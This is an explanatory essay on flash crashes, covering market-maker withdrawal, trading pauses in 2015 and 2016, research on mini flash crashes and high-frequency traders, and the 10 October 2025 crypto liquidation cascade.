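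Each firm has good reason to withdraw. On 15 October the gap between the best buying and selling prices in futures averaged about 0.04% of the price. A market maker that sold $10m and bought it back at unchanged prices would have earned just under $4,000. At the height of the rise, prices rose about 0.2% a minute, so waiting one minute to buy back would have cost more than $20,000. Offering $1m instead of $10m would have cut that loss by nine-tenths.

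Staying in the market is even riskier when others leave. Suppose ten market makers offer $10m each and buyers want $50m. If the orders are shared evenly, each sells $5m. If nine withdraw, the tenth sells its whole $10m at the old price and then has to buy it back in a rising market with no one else selling. The Joint Staff Report describes quick cancellation as "a rational risk management device" for firms whose offers are binding.

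Rising volatility may not be the only reason fast market makers leave the market. *The Treasury Market Flash Event of February 25, 2021* (Aronovich, Dobrev and Meldrum, 2021) compared ten sudden drops in the number of offers for ten-year Treasuries and found little correlation between volatility and either the size of the drop or the time the market took to recover. Fast market makers can profit from volatile prices as long as their programs can still work out the right price. Market commentary in 2021 suggested that some had withdrawn when the usual relationships between asset prices broke down. Ten episodes are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that firms leave when they stop trusting their models, whether or not prices are moving fast.

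A drop in offers also does less damage if new ones arrive quickly. On that day in February 2021, offers for both ten-year and 30-year Treasuries fell sharply. Trading costs for the ten-year stayed fairly stable because market makers kept refilling the order book, but they could not keep up with orders for the 30-year. In October 2014, the price recovered in minutes, but the order book took five business days to regain three-quarters of what it had lost.

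Thin order books can come before a crash as well as result from one. Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues found that liquidity vanished ahead of sudden price moves in German and Italian government bonds. In the US Treasury market in 2014, offers had also been disappearing for an hour before prices jumped.

Banks once absorbed more risk by holding bonds for days, partly to satisfy regular customers. *Fragilities in the U.S. Treasury Market* (Bouveret, Breuer and colleagues, 2015) reports that traditional market makers increasingly pass risk on instead of keeping it. The paper recommends incentives for providing liquidity, which would change what is prudent for each firm in a way that better trading software would not.

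### Does "no fault found" mean there was no fault?

The agencies' data for 2014 left out trades between dealers and their customers, as well as interest-rate swaps and options, which some investors suspected of adding to the move. US brokers had to start reporting their Treasury trades to FINRA in July 2017, but these reports do not include the trading programs' instructions. Aronovich and colleagues could not work out from the data available in 2021 how firms' algorithms functioned or when staff switched them off.

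Even so, many faults would have left a trace. Knight's error left it with huge unwanted positions, and Citigroup's produced many enormous orders. The agencies searched for both kinds of evidence and found neither. A faulty program that bought and sold equal amounts would be harder to spot, so the self-trading is the best remaining candidate for a fault. It accounted for almost a fifth of net aggressive buying in ten-year bonds while prices rose. Removing it would have left the other four-fifths, although some of that buying may have been a reaction to the self-trades. On this evidence, the replacement test suggests an interaction effect.

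The test gives a less certain result for 2007, because nobody outside the industry knows why the first fund sold. If the sale was a mistake and b was well below 1, correcting the mistake would have prevented most of the losses. If a lender demanded its money back, a fund with perfect software would have had to sell too. There is better evidence that the funds held similar positions than there is for what triggered the first sale, and those shared positions would have made any large, hurried sale by one of the funds dangerous.

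A stronger objection is that borrowing so much was bad judgement, so the funds were not competent in the second sense, of serving their owners well. Their risk models were partly to blame. Khandani and Lo argue that standard models treat risk as outside a fund's control, even though a popular strategy creates risk because so many investors may have to leave it at the same time. They also dismiss the idea that a strategy works except during 25-standard-deviation events. If such events happen, the model's estimate of their probability was wrong.

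But one fund could not have prevented the crash by borrowing less. At 2:1 leverage, it would have lost about 7% over the three days instead of 25%. Until then, it would have earned a quarter as much as its rivals, before trading costs, and many of its investors would probably have left. Leverage was also less reckless for funds whose lenders were willing to wait out the losses, since the simulated strategy's five daily returns at 8:1 added up to a loss of only 1.72% for the week.

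If all the funds had borrowed less, the losses would probably have been much smaller. Khandani and Lo doubt that an agreement to borrow less could last without someone to enforce it, because each manager would gain by borrowing more while the others held back. They expect competition to produce an "arms race" in leverage.

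## Trading pauses that spread the trouble: US stocks in 2015 and sterling in 2016

A trader gains little by holding back for the good of the market, but an exchange can make everyone stop at once. After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges and regulators introduced pauses for single stocks and tightened an existing rule for pausing the whole market. On 24 August 2015, sharp price moves set off more than a thousand single-stock pauses, mostly in funds that hold shares. Some of these funds traded far below the value of their holdings. In October 2016, a pause in sterling futures may have deepened a crash in the currency itself. As far as is known, the pauses worked as written on both days.

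### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The exchanges first ran a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks. Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps a stock's price within a moving band, was meant to replace that trial, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). The new mechanism took effect in stages from April 2013. NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* contains the rules as they stood in 2016.

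The band is centered on a reference price, the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. It extends 5% above and below that price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. Both percentages double in the first 15 minutes and last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 in the five minutes before 11 a.m. The band runs from $95 to $105. Heavy selling then uses up the buy offers, and the price drops to $95. No exchange may carry out a trade below that, so a seller who would accept $90 has to wait at $95. If the lowest sell offer is $95 and no buyer takes it, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, buyers take every share on offer at $95 or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading on every US venue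 for at least five minutes. It then holds an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

The band limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. If the average falls to $99, the lower limit falls to $94.05, so a steady decline may never trigger a pause. The reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and each new reference price stays in place for at least 30 seconds. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 36% at their low in 2010. Under this rule, trading would have stopped when they were down about 5%, and buyers would have had five minutes to place orders.

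The market-wide pause stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close. A 13% fall brings a second pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

Asian share prices had fallen sharply overnight because of worries about China's economy. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the research note SEC staff published that December. E-Mini futures fell 5% before US stock markets opened, triggering a pause in futures trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price.

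Small investors sent an unusually large volume of market orders. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report, that market orders there accounted for 6.5 times as many shares as usual between 9:30 and 10:00. Many of these orders appear to have been stop-losses. Meanwhile, the number of shares on offer near the best price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below for ETFs and similar products.

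Fewer offers meant a higher feedback ratio. Even among the 41 largest companies, the shares of 21 (51%) fell by at least 10% during the day, compared with 30% of the other 4,000 or so.

Limit Up-Limit Down produced 1,278 pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses, and the rest averaged more than three each. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found one fund that paused 11 times, which must have stopped trading in it for at least 55 minutes.

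### Why funds fell below the value of their holdings

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders profit from any gap. If a fund trades at $98 while its holdings are worth $100, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the holdings short and gain about $2. The market maker must know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them. White (2016), then chair of the SEC, explained in *Equity Market Structure in 2016 and for the Future* that when trading in the holdings becomes disorderly, market makers cannot value the fund reliably, and its price can move far from its implied value.

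Many of the holdings had no up-to-date price on their main exchange that morning. The NYSE uses human specialists to help open trading on volatile days, which takes time. It had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists by 9:35, and 86% by 9:45. These shares were already trading on other exchanges, but with few offers.

An invented fund shows why missing prices matter. It holds equal dollar amounts of 100 stocks and was worth $100 a share on Friday. On Monday morning, 40 of the stocks have opened, all down 5%. A market maker thinks the other 60 could open 3% to 15% down, so the fund could be worth between $89.00 and $96.20. A cautious market maker will offer no more than $89. The fund's price can drop to that level even if the other 60 stocks then open only 3% down.

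A pause in trading a fund's holdings creates the same uncertainty. It also prevents market makers from selling those holdings to offset the risk of buying the fund. They can sell a similar fund or a futures contract instead, but those may be paused too.

Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation, however. Three large funds track the S&P 500 and own essentially the same shares. The prices of SPY and Vanguard's VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price, while the price of iShares' IVV strayed far from it and trading in it was paused twice. Between the two pauses, the gap between IVV's best buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its average, compared with about six times for the other two funds.

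Wilson and colleagues also cite QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares. All of those shares opened at exactly 9:30, but QQQ traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. They conclude that the NYSE's slow openings were at most a secondary factor. The example supports that conclusion, though it also suits their employer. They also note that funds of foreign shares or bonds routinely trade in an orderly way without live prices for their holdings.

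In interviews for the same report, market makers said they had wanted to buy more but that restrictions stopped them. Pauses in related securities kept them from offsetting their risk. Futures had reached their own price limits, and a market-wide pause seemed possible. Short-sale restrictions applied to more than 2,000 securities, which market makers could generally sell short only at a price above the best buy offer. Some firms reached the automatic risk limits that the Market Access Rule requires, and others feared that exchanges would cancel their trades. Most of the restrictions they named are safeguards, and several were introduced after the 2010 crash, though firms have an obvious interest in blaming rules for their own withdrawal.

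In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) studied 926 ETFs and compared the 231 that paused with the rest. They sorted the funds into four equal groups by each characteristic they examined. The quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The ratio was five times for drops in liquidity and 21 times for similarity to the S&P 500's daily returns. Funds that follow the whole US market are an obvious thing to sell for investors who want to get out of shares quickly.

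The liquidity measure covers only the first minute of trading. A pause could begin only after a security had spent 15 seconds in a limit state, so much of the drop in liquidity must have happened before the pauses.

### Trouble when trading resumed

The band also slows recoveries. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $80 after a pause. With a 5% band, its price can rise only to $84, the upper limit. If buyers keep pushing the price to the limit, and each auction reopens the fund there after a pause, it pauses at $84, $88.20, $92.61 and $97.24 before $100 falls within the band. Those four pauses take at least 20 minutes, even though everyone is now trying to correct the price. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the number and rapid succession of pauses on 24 August made it harder for prices to rebound quickly.

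The auctions made this worse. NYSE Arca, which lists most exchange-traded products, limited how far the price could move in each reopening auction. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that these auctions left many orders unfilled. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* records that Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told the committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions, which kept the cycle going. The fund industry's trade group, ICI, complained that the rules did not require exchanges to reopen stocks in the same way.

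The market-wide pause never took effect, and the slow openings were a likely reason. The company that calculates the S&P 500 generally uses prices from each stock's main exchange. For NYSE stocks that had not opened, it used Friday's closing prices, so the published index fell only 5.2%. At live prices from all exchanges, the shares SPY owns were down 8%, past the 7% trigger. A 15-minute pause might have given the NYSE time to open its stocks, or might have frightened sellers further.

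One firm's systems did fail that day. White (2016) recalled in *Keynote Address Investment Company Institute 2016 General Meeting* that a service provider could not calculate the value of certain funds on time. Gerig and Murphy's explanation of the pauses does not depend on this fault.

### What the exchanges changed

The NYSE stopped accepting stop-loss orders, though brokers can still hold them for customers and send a market order when the stop price is reached. NYSE Arca widened the price limits in its auctions and began extending pauses automatically if buy and sell orders were too far out of balance.

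The exchanges also agreed on a twelfth amendment to Limit Up-Limit Down. Under the existing rules, other venues could resume trading ten minutes after a pause began even if the listing exchange had not reopened the stock, and in some cases the first trade after a pause could happen without a price band. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) describes the new procedure, in which everyone waits for the listing exchange's auction unless that exchange has a technical problem, and nobody trades without a band. The SEC approved the amendment in January 2017, and NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* gave the third quarter of that year as the planned start. The Limit Up-Limit Down trial became permanent in October 2019, according to MIAX's *PRIME Pilot Reports*.

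These changes mainly improve how trading restarts. They do not help a market maker who cannot offset risk because a related security is paused, and they can make individual pauses longer. Wilson and colleagues listed common pause rules for shares, funds and futures only as an idea for further study. The SEC's consultants suggested research that could help the agency decide whether to exempt ETFs from the bands while most of their holdings are trading normally.

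### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell from about $1.26 to as low as $1.15, then rebounded to $1.24, The Independent reported. The main official account, written by a committee of central bankers, is BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), which puts the fall at around 9% and attributes it to several factors.

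*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), by three Bank of England staff members, examines the event second by second on one platform, which normally handles 5% to 10% of trading between the pound and the dollar. In the minute before the crash, the platform had about £60m of orders near the current price. Sell orders began to outnumber buy orders at about 00:07:00, and in the next 15 seconds the pound lost 1.8%. By 00:07:17 there were almost no buy orders. They came back after about half a minute, nearly vanished again shortly after 00:09, and built up from 00:09:30.

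Noss and colleagues then used past data to estimate that the observed selling should have moved the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on their assumptions. The fall in the first 15 seconds was within that range, so one large sell order could account for it. But even the highest estimate is less than a third of the total fall, and the rest probably happened because buyers withdrew.

The hour made this more likely. The BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* noted that it was the middle of the night in London and early morning in Asia, when few sterling dealers were active. Some of the staff on duty had lower risk limits than their daytime colleagues. The BIS committee adds that staff who knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions appear to have amplified the fall. This may be a component fault in the second sense, since a program can run as written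 and still be wrong for a thin market.

Stop-losses and options both added to the selling. Some options give their holder the right to sell pounds at a fixed price. A bank that has sold such options loses more as the pound falls, so it sells pounds to offset the risk, and has to sell more the further the pound drops. For example, a bank that has sold options on £100m might need to have sold £30m in total when the pound is at $1.26 and £50m at $1.22, so a fall between those prices makes it sell another £20m, much as a stop-loss would.

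A pause in sterling futures may then have reduced liquidity further. Futures trade on an exchange with public prices, while the currency itself trades across many banks and platforms. Some market makers are thought to use the futures price as a guide when setting prices elsewhere. When the exchange automatically paused futures trading, they lost that guide and may have offered less or withdrawn. Limit Up-Limit Down stops trading in a stock everywhere at once, but during the futures pause traders could still sell pounds on other platforms, where there may have been fewer buyers as a result. Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight to give this explanation.

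The committee found no material losses at the institutions most important to the financial system and very limited effects on other markets. Its lessons fed into a new code of conduct for currency trading, which requires traders to consider the disruptive consequences of their activity and so makes competence in the third sense a professional duty.

### Would the markets have crashed without the pauses?

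Pause mechanisms working without faults would have stopped trading at the same moments, so neither crash came from a component fault in the first sense. In 2015 the bands also achieved their narrowest purpose, preventing trades at absurd prices. They were less effective at keeping the market orderly, the exchanges' wider aim, because each pause depended only on the price of one security, even when traders needed that security to price or offset another.

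Removing the pauses would probably not have prevented either crash. Futures had fallen 5% before the US stock market opened in 2015, and liquidity had dropped in the first minute of trading. A fund's price also had to reach the edge of its band before trading in the fund could pause. In Gerig and Murphy's sample, 78% of the funds that paused had their first pause in the first 15 minutes, when the edge was at least 10% from the reference price. A pause cannot have caused the fall that triggered it, though it may have caused later falls in related funds and delayed their recovery. Sterling, too, had probably started to fall before the futures pause, since sharp price moves trigger such pauses.

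Both crashes therefore seem to have come from the interaction of working systems, and the pauses may have prolonged them. Better coordination might have shortened the crashes. In 2015, for instance, exchanges could have widened a fund's price band while its price was moving back towards the value of its holdings.

### Evidence that pauses help

The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 came just before prices turned, although confused data may have affected the timing. Wilson and colleagues argue that the 2015 pauses also protected investors, because they stopped large market orders from trading with the few remaining offers to buy at ever lower prices. An investor whose stop-loss triggered during a pause might have got a better price in the auction.

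The market-wide pause had its main test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days as the pandemic spread, triggering a pause each time. A working group of exchanges and investment firms reported in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed trading. But they did not reliably end the falls. The index closed below the trigger level on three of the four days, down 7.6% on 9 March, 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March. It closed above that level only on 18 March, when it ended down 5.2%. However, investors had real news to react to, and a pause is not meant to stop prices from reflecting it.

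China had a worse experience with its market-wide circuit breakers, which triggered on their first day, in January 2016, as The Trade reported. Trading stopped for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Anyone who still held shares when trading resumed had good reason to sell before a further fall of two percentage points ended trading for the day. The rule triggered again three days later, and the authorities suspended it that week. The US rule leaves a gap of six percentage points between its first and second pauses, and 13 between the first pause and the end of trading, so sellers have less reason to hurry. Even so, US market makers gave fear of a market-wide pause as one reason for holding back in 2015.

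The effect of a trading pause is hard to measure because nobody can observe how far the price would have fallen without it. For this reason, Gerig and Murphy counted pauses instead of price falls. The clearest comparison, between similar securities that did and did not pause, is also flawed. A security pauses because its trading has already gone wrong, so the two groups differ from the start.

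## Small crashes in single stocks: how common they are and who causes them

The famous crashes are few, and each had its own mix of news, rules and large orders. Smaller crashes in single stocks have happened thousands of times, so researchers can count them and look for patterns. Several studies use a definition from Nanex, the data company that studied the quote delays of 6 May 2010. A stock has a mini flash crash if its price falls at least ten times without rising, all within 1.5 seconds, and loses more than 0.8% in total. The same movement upwards counts as a spike, and the studies usually analyse crashes and spikes together.

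### Crowds of programs or single orders

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, about 12 per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were roughly ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. People need about a second to notice a change and act on it, so the researchers concluded that programs alone drove the shortest events.

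One proposed explanation for these small crashes uses a model of competing traders. Each trader looks at whether the last m price moves were up or down, then follows whichever of its strategies has done best recently. The model has 2^(m+1) strategies. With 160 traders and m at 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so traders seldom choose the same one. With m at 3 there are only 16, so an average of ten traders share each strategy and buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders instead of its square root, so four times as many traders make the swings four times as large, compared with twice as large in an uncrowded market.

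Every trader in this model uses the strategy that has worked best for it, so the crashes come from how the traders interact and don't require any of them to be faulty. More varied strategies reduce the crashes, and adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones should shrink the swings about tenfold. Smarter programs would help only if they also reached different conclusions from one another.

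The link between the model and the data is weak, though. Johnson and colleagues assume that very fast programs must be simple and therefore have few strategies to choose from. Their price data did not identify the traders, so ten falls in a row could have come from ten programs that each sold once, or from one large sell order that used up ten standing offers to buy.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, favour the explanation that a single order causes the crash. They studied 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and from May 2010, using the labels that exchanges attach to trades. In 68% of events, the trades that moved the price were labelled as intermarket sweep orders, which a trader sends to several exchanges at once. US rules protect the best offer on each exchange, so a seller generally cannot accept a worse price on one exchange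 while ignoring the best offer on another. A sweep order satisfies this rule by taking all the best offers at the same time, but the rule does not protect the offers behind them.

Here are invented order books for one stock on two exchanges.

| Price | Shares buyers want on exchange A | Shares buyers want on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 200 | 200 |
| $49.99 | | 2,000 |
| $49.80 | 100 | |
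| $49.50 | 300 | |

Suppose a program has to sell 600 shares immediately. It sends 200 to exchange B, where they sell at the best price, and 400 to exchange A, where 200 sell at $50.00, 100 at $49.80 and 100 at $49.50. The price on A has dropped 1%, while buyers on B still want 2,000 shares at $49.99. Selling the last 200 shares on B instead would have moved the price by only one cent and earned the owner $68 more. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, then immediately returned to their earlier price. Of those trades, 57 were labelled as sweep orders, the type of order in this example.

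Johnson and colleagues had argued that spikes were as common as crashes, so a rule that applied only to falling prices could not have caused them. That argument does not count against sweep orders, which work the same way for buying and selling. But Golub and colleagues did not show that a single trader sent each burst of orders. They checked the labels on the trades, and several programs reacting to one another with sweep orders would produce the same labels. More than a quarter of the events fitted neither the sweep-order category nor their other one, in which an exchange forwards part of an order automatically. In 38% of events, nobody traded at the best displayed price, apparently because the trader who posted it had already cancelled.

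*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence for the role of single orders. In at least 60% of the events it covers, one market order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Such an order may be a trader's mistake. According to *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017), the SEC attributes most mini flash crashes to human error and related failures of risk management.

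When one order does most of the damage, the replacement test often points to one program, even if there was no mistake. The program in the example ran as written, but a better one would have sold more shares on exchange B. It therefore had a component fault in the second sense, because it served its owner badly, unless speed was worth more than $68 to the owner.

A single order can still be a reaction to something else. An earlier version of Braun and colleagues' study, *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), describes crashes in the stocks of eight energy companies within one second on 10 December 2008. One program may have been selling a basket of shares, or several programs may have been responding to the same signal.

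### How a definition selects a cause

A 1.5-second limit leaves time for a large order and a few automatic reactions, but not for a fund to sell steadily or for a firm's staff to switch off a program. Studies that use this limit will therefore tend to find causes in order routing and the state of the order book. A longer limit gives other traders time to respond.

Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, look for price trends that are too steep for the usual randomness of the market to explain. Suppose a price moves up or down by 0.01% every second at random. Most of these moves cancel out, so after 400 seconds the price has typically moved by only

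0.01% × √400 = 0.2%

If the price has fallen 1.2%, the trend is six times what randomness would usually produce. The actual test estimates the recent trend and volatility, giving more weight to the latest prices, and flags a "drift burst" when the trend is large enough relative to the volatility. Both the stock crash of 6 May 2010 and the Treasury rally of 15 October 2014 stand out clearly.

Christensen and colleagues found more than a thousand drift bursts, or about one a week, in several years of prices for heavily traded futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Most were moves of 0.25% to 2%, and roughly two thirds reversed to some extent.

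To explain the reversals, they draw on an older model in which cautious market makers buy from a seller in a hurry. The price must fall far enough for the expected rebound to pay them for their risk. If volatility and their caution stay the same, that discount is proportional to

size of the order ÷ (1 + number of market makers)

When five of nine market makers leave, the divisor drops from ten to five and the discount doubles. The price can therefore fall and rebound without anyone making an error. Christensen and colleagues also found larger reversals after bursts with heavier trading, as we would expect from this explanation.

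The method in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) picks out different events from a simple search for big moves. On 25 June 2013, shares in the French company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. No ten-second fall that day exceeded 0.25%, and the largest came earlier in the morning, during a volatile spell that left the price roughly where it had started. The paper points out that a search for large ten-second moves would have missed the crash.

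Many of the events in these studies also don't meet the strict definition of a flash crash, which is a fall that mostly reverses. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% recovered completely within the next 100 trades, although a quarter had almost recovered after one trade. Some small crashes are probably prices adjusting very quickly to information.

### Do high-frequency traders calm these moves?

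Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that high-frequency traders usually supply liquidity during extreme moves in one stock, but use it up when several stocks move together. The version of the study that the journal accepted is in co-author Sokolov's thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

The researchers divided trading in 40 large stocks in 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the most extreme price moves, after adjusting for moves in the whole market. This gave 45,200 events with an average move of 0.48%. Records from the Nasdaq exchange showed whether the buyer or seller in each trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms. In an average event, these firms traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the move by accepting other traders' offers and 2,539 shares against it through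 their own standing offers, a net 243 shares against the move.

That average hides a reversal.

| Sample stocks with an extreme move at once | Events | Net trading by high-frequency firms, per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,296 shares against the move |
| 2 | 7,326 | close to zero |
| 3 | 4,353 | 389 shares with the move |
| 10 | 690 | 796 shares with the move |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 shares with the move |

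Sokolov suggests that risk limits are responsible. A firm that buys one falling stock can wait for it to recover, but a firm that buys ten at once has a much larger position, all of which could lose money at the same time. By a rough estimate, the high-frequency firms would have lost $936 from an unfavourable move in the ten seconds after an extreme move in one stock, and over $5,000 after extreme moves in more than ten. The data did not show each firm's holdings or its trades on other exchanges, so this explanation is an inference.

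Studies of shorter events found more harm from high-frequency traders. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that these traders significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms*, again found that the traders made the moves worse, but found no evidence that they triggered them. Desagre and colleagues warn regulators that the answer depends on how researchers identify the events. These findings and those for longer events can both be true if high-frequency traders sell during the first second and buy during the next nine.

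Which traders count as high-frequency also matters. Bellia and colleagues used 2013 data on 37 French stocks. The data separated specialist high-frequency firms from investment banks with their own fast programs, and market making from other trading. The Nasdaq label covers mainly the specialists, but the banks accounted for 61% of trades in the French data. Using the drift burst test, Bellia and colleagues found 148 crashes, with an average fall of 1.35% in nine and a half minutes, and none triggered the exchange's safeguards.

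The banks' fast programs, trading the banks' own money, usually started the selling. Prices stayed well below their earlier level afterwards, which suggests that these sellers had relevant information. In the 121 crashes that hit stocks separately, the banks' market makers bought from them and lost about €2,800 per crash on average. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the exchange would have paid the market makers about €28 for supplying all the liquidity the sellers needed.

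In the other 27 crashes, which hit many stocks together, the same market makers sold. Their average loss was €76, too small to distinguish from zero. Slower traders did most of the buying, largely through old offers they had not cancelled in time. Market makers at specialist firms ended with almost no position, but they kept revising their offers, which helped push prices down. The researchers call the banks' selling rational, even though it made the crashes worse.

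These 27 crashes happened on two days, 17 April and 3 September. The French government announced new budget measures on 17 April, so that day's fall may not be typical. But the clustering matches the much larger US sample, where 57% of extreme moves coincided with at least one other.

The FCA studied mini crashes and rallies in 350 UK stocks from January 2014 to June 2015. Firms that trade mainly for clients, often with technology like that of high-frequency firms, appeared to drive the price moves. High-frequency firms made the moves worse and profited from them, according to Barnes in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*.

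The famous cases are a poor guide to the most common kind of small crash, in which one large order meets a thin order book and fast traders may soon take the other side. The famous cases are more like the small crashes that hit many stocks at once, when traders who normally absorb selling have reason to protect themselves by selling too, as some did in 2010.

### Have small crashes become rarer?

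The available counts cover too few years to establish a trend, but they do not show a decline. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied Nanex's definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in two separate years. They found 526 events in 2014, about five per stock, and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on 28 January, including 444 in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969, or nearly ten per stock, which is still 84% higher than in 2014.

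Only 81 stocks were in both samples, and market conditions differed, which can greatly affect the count. Golub and colleagues counted 2,919 events across the US market in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, but only 491 in May 2010, a month that included the most famous flash crash. Their figures are not comparable with those for 2014 and 2021 because they cover far more stocks. The counts therefore cannot show whether small crashes became rarer after the reforms of 2010 to 2013, and even the 2025 study's data end in 2021.

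The reforms had limited power over such events anyway, because a fall of 0.8% is normally too small to reach the edge of a Limit Up-Limit Down band. Most of the events that Henrichs and colleagues found came just after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when there are fewer offers in the order book. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel offers, leaving holes in the order book, and that an incoming market order then trades at a price on the far side of a hole. This happens in much the same way whether a person or a program sends the order.

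Henrichs and colleagues also found similar patterns in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although programs had replaced people in most trading by 2021. This is some evidence that better technology does not steadily remove small crashes. The researchers could not observe how well any program served its owner, so the finding does not test whether the programs were competent.

If the number of events did fall, better programs would be only one possible reason. Calmer markets would also reduce the count, because the 0.8% threshold doesn't adjust for volatility, and a change in how traders split their orders between exchanges would reduce it too. Even if better programs caused the fall, they might have done so only by reducing clumsy single orders, and the danger of many traders selling together would remain.

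A flat count of crashes over time would not prove that programs had stopped improving. Faster trading brings more events within the 1.5-second limit, because selling that once took three seconds may now take one. Better order routing could be preventing some crashes while quicker cancellation of offers causes others. To separate these effects, researchers would need records that identify traders across all exchanges, and a count that adjusts for volatility and distinguishes single large orders from chains of reactions. Applying a method like that of Brogaard and colleagues to each year separately would not show the trend, because it would always select the most extreme 0.1% of that year's moves.

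## 10 October 2025: the crypto liquidation cascade

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 is unusually well documented because one large exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every trade and marks the forced ones. Records of stock trades rarely show who sold during a crash, or whether they had a choice. Bitcoin lost more than $10,000 in minutes, and many smaller coins lost over half their value. By the most widely quoted count, exchanges closed at least $19bn of borrowers' positions. Some people blamed a pricing fault at Binance, the largest crypto exchange, while others blamed a chain of forced sales, each triggering the next. The evidence counts against the simplest version of each explanation.

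### Perpetual futures and auto-deleveraging

Nearly all the crypto futures positions open that day were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders take a long position if they expect the price to rise and a short position if they expect it to fall, and every long has a matching short. Regular payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to the coin's. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026), a mathematical study of how perpetual futures exchanges handle losses, notes that some allow positions worth 125 times the trader's collateral. The limit for share-index futures in Chicago is around 10 to 15 times.

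Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 long position. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange sells the position after a 9% fall, when $100 is left. If prices are dropping fast, the exchange may not find a buyer until the price is 12% below where it started. The loss is then $1,200, and the exchange is $200 short of what it owes the traders on the winning side.

An exchange first covers such gaps from an insurance fund. If the fund is too small, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning positions to cover the losses. In the example, the exchange could close a winner's short position against the failed long at 10% below the starting price instead of 12%. The winner gives up $200 of profit, which covers the gap. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), the exchange does this by rule and at once because it often has no practical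 way to recover the money later where users hold their own coins.

Hyperliquid has an extra step before auto-deleveraging. When a trader's collateral falls below two thirds of the required minimum, a vault takes over the position, according to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*. Auto-deleveraging follows only if the vault cannot keep the exchange solvent.

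### The evening in order

Markets were already nervous because China had announced tighter controls on rare-earth exports the day before. At 4:50 p.m. in New York (20:50 UTC), after the US stock market had closed, Donald Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff, the journalist Molly White recounts in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Crypto markets never close, so they were fully exposed to the news.

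Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, an analysis by a crypto data company, dates the tariff announcement to 14:57 UTC and attributes the start of the cascade, over five hours later, to a "collateral crash" at 20:50. White's timing suggests a simpler explanation for the delay, since the threat of a 100% tariff came just as the steep fall began.

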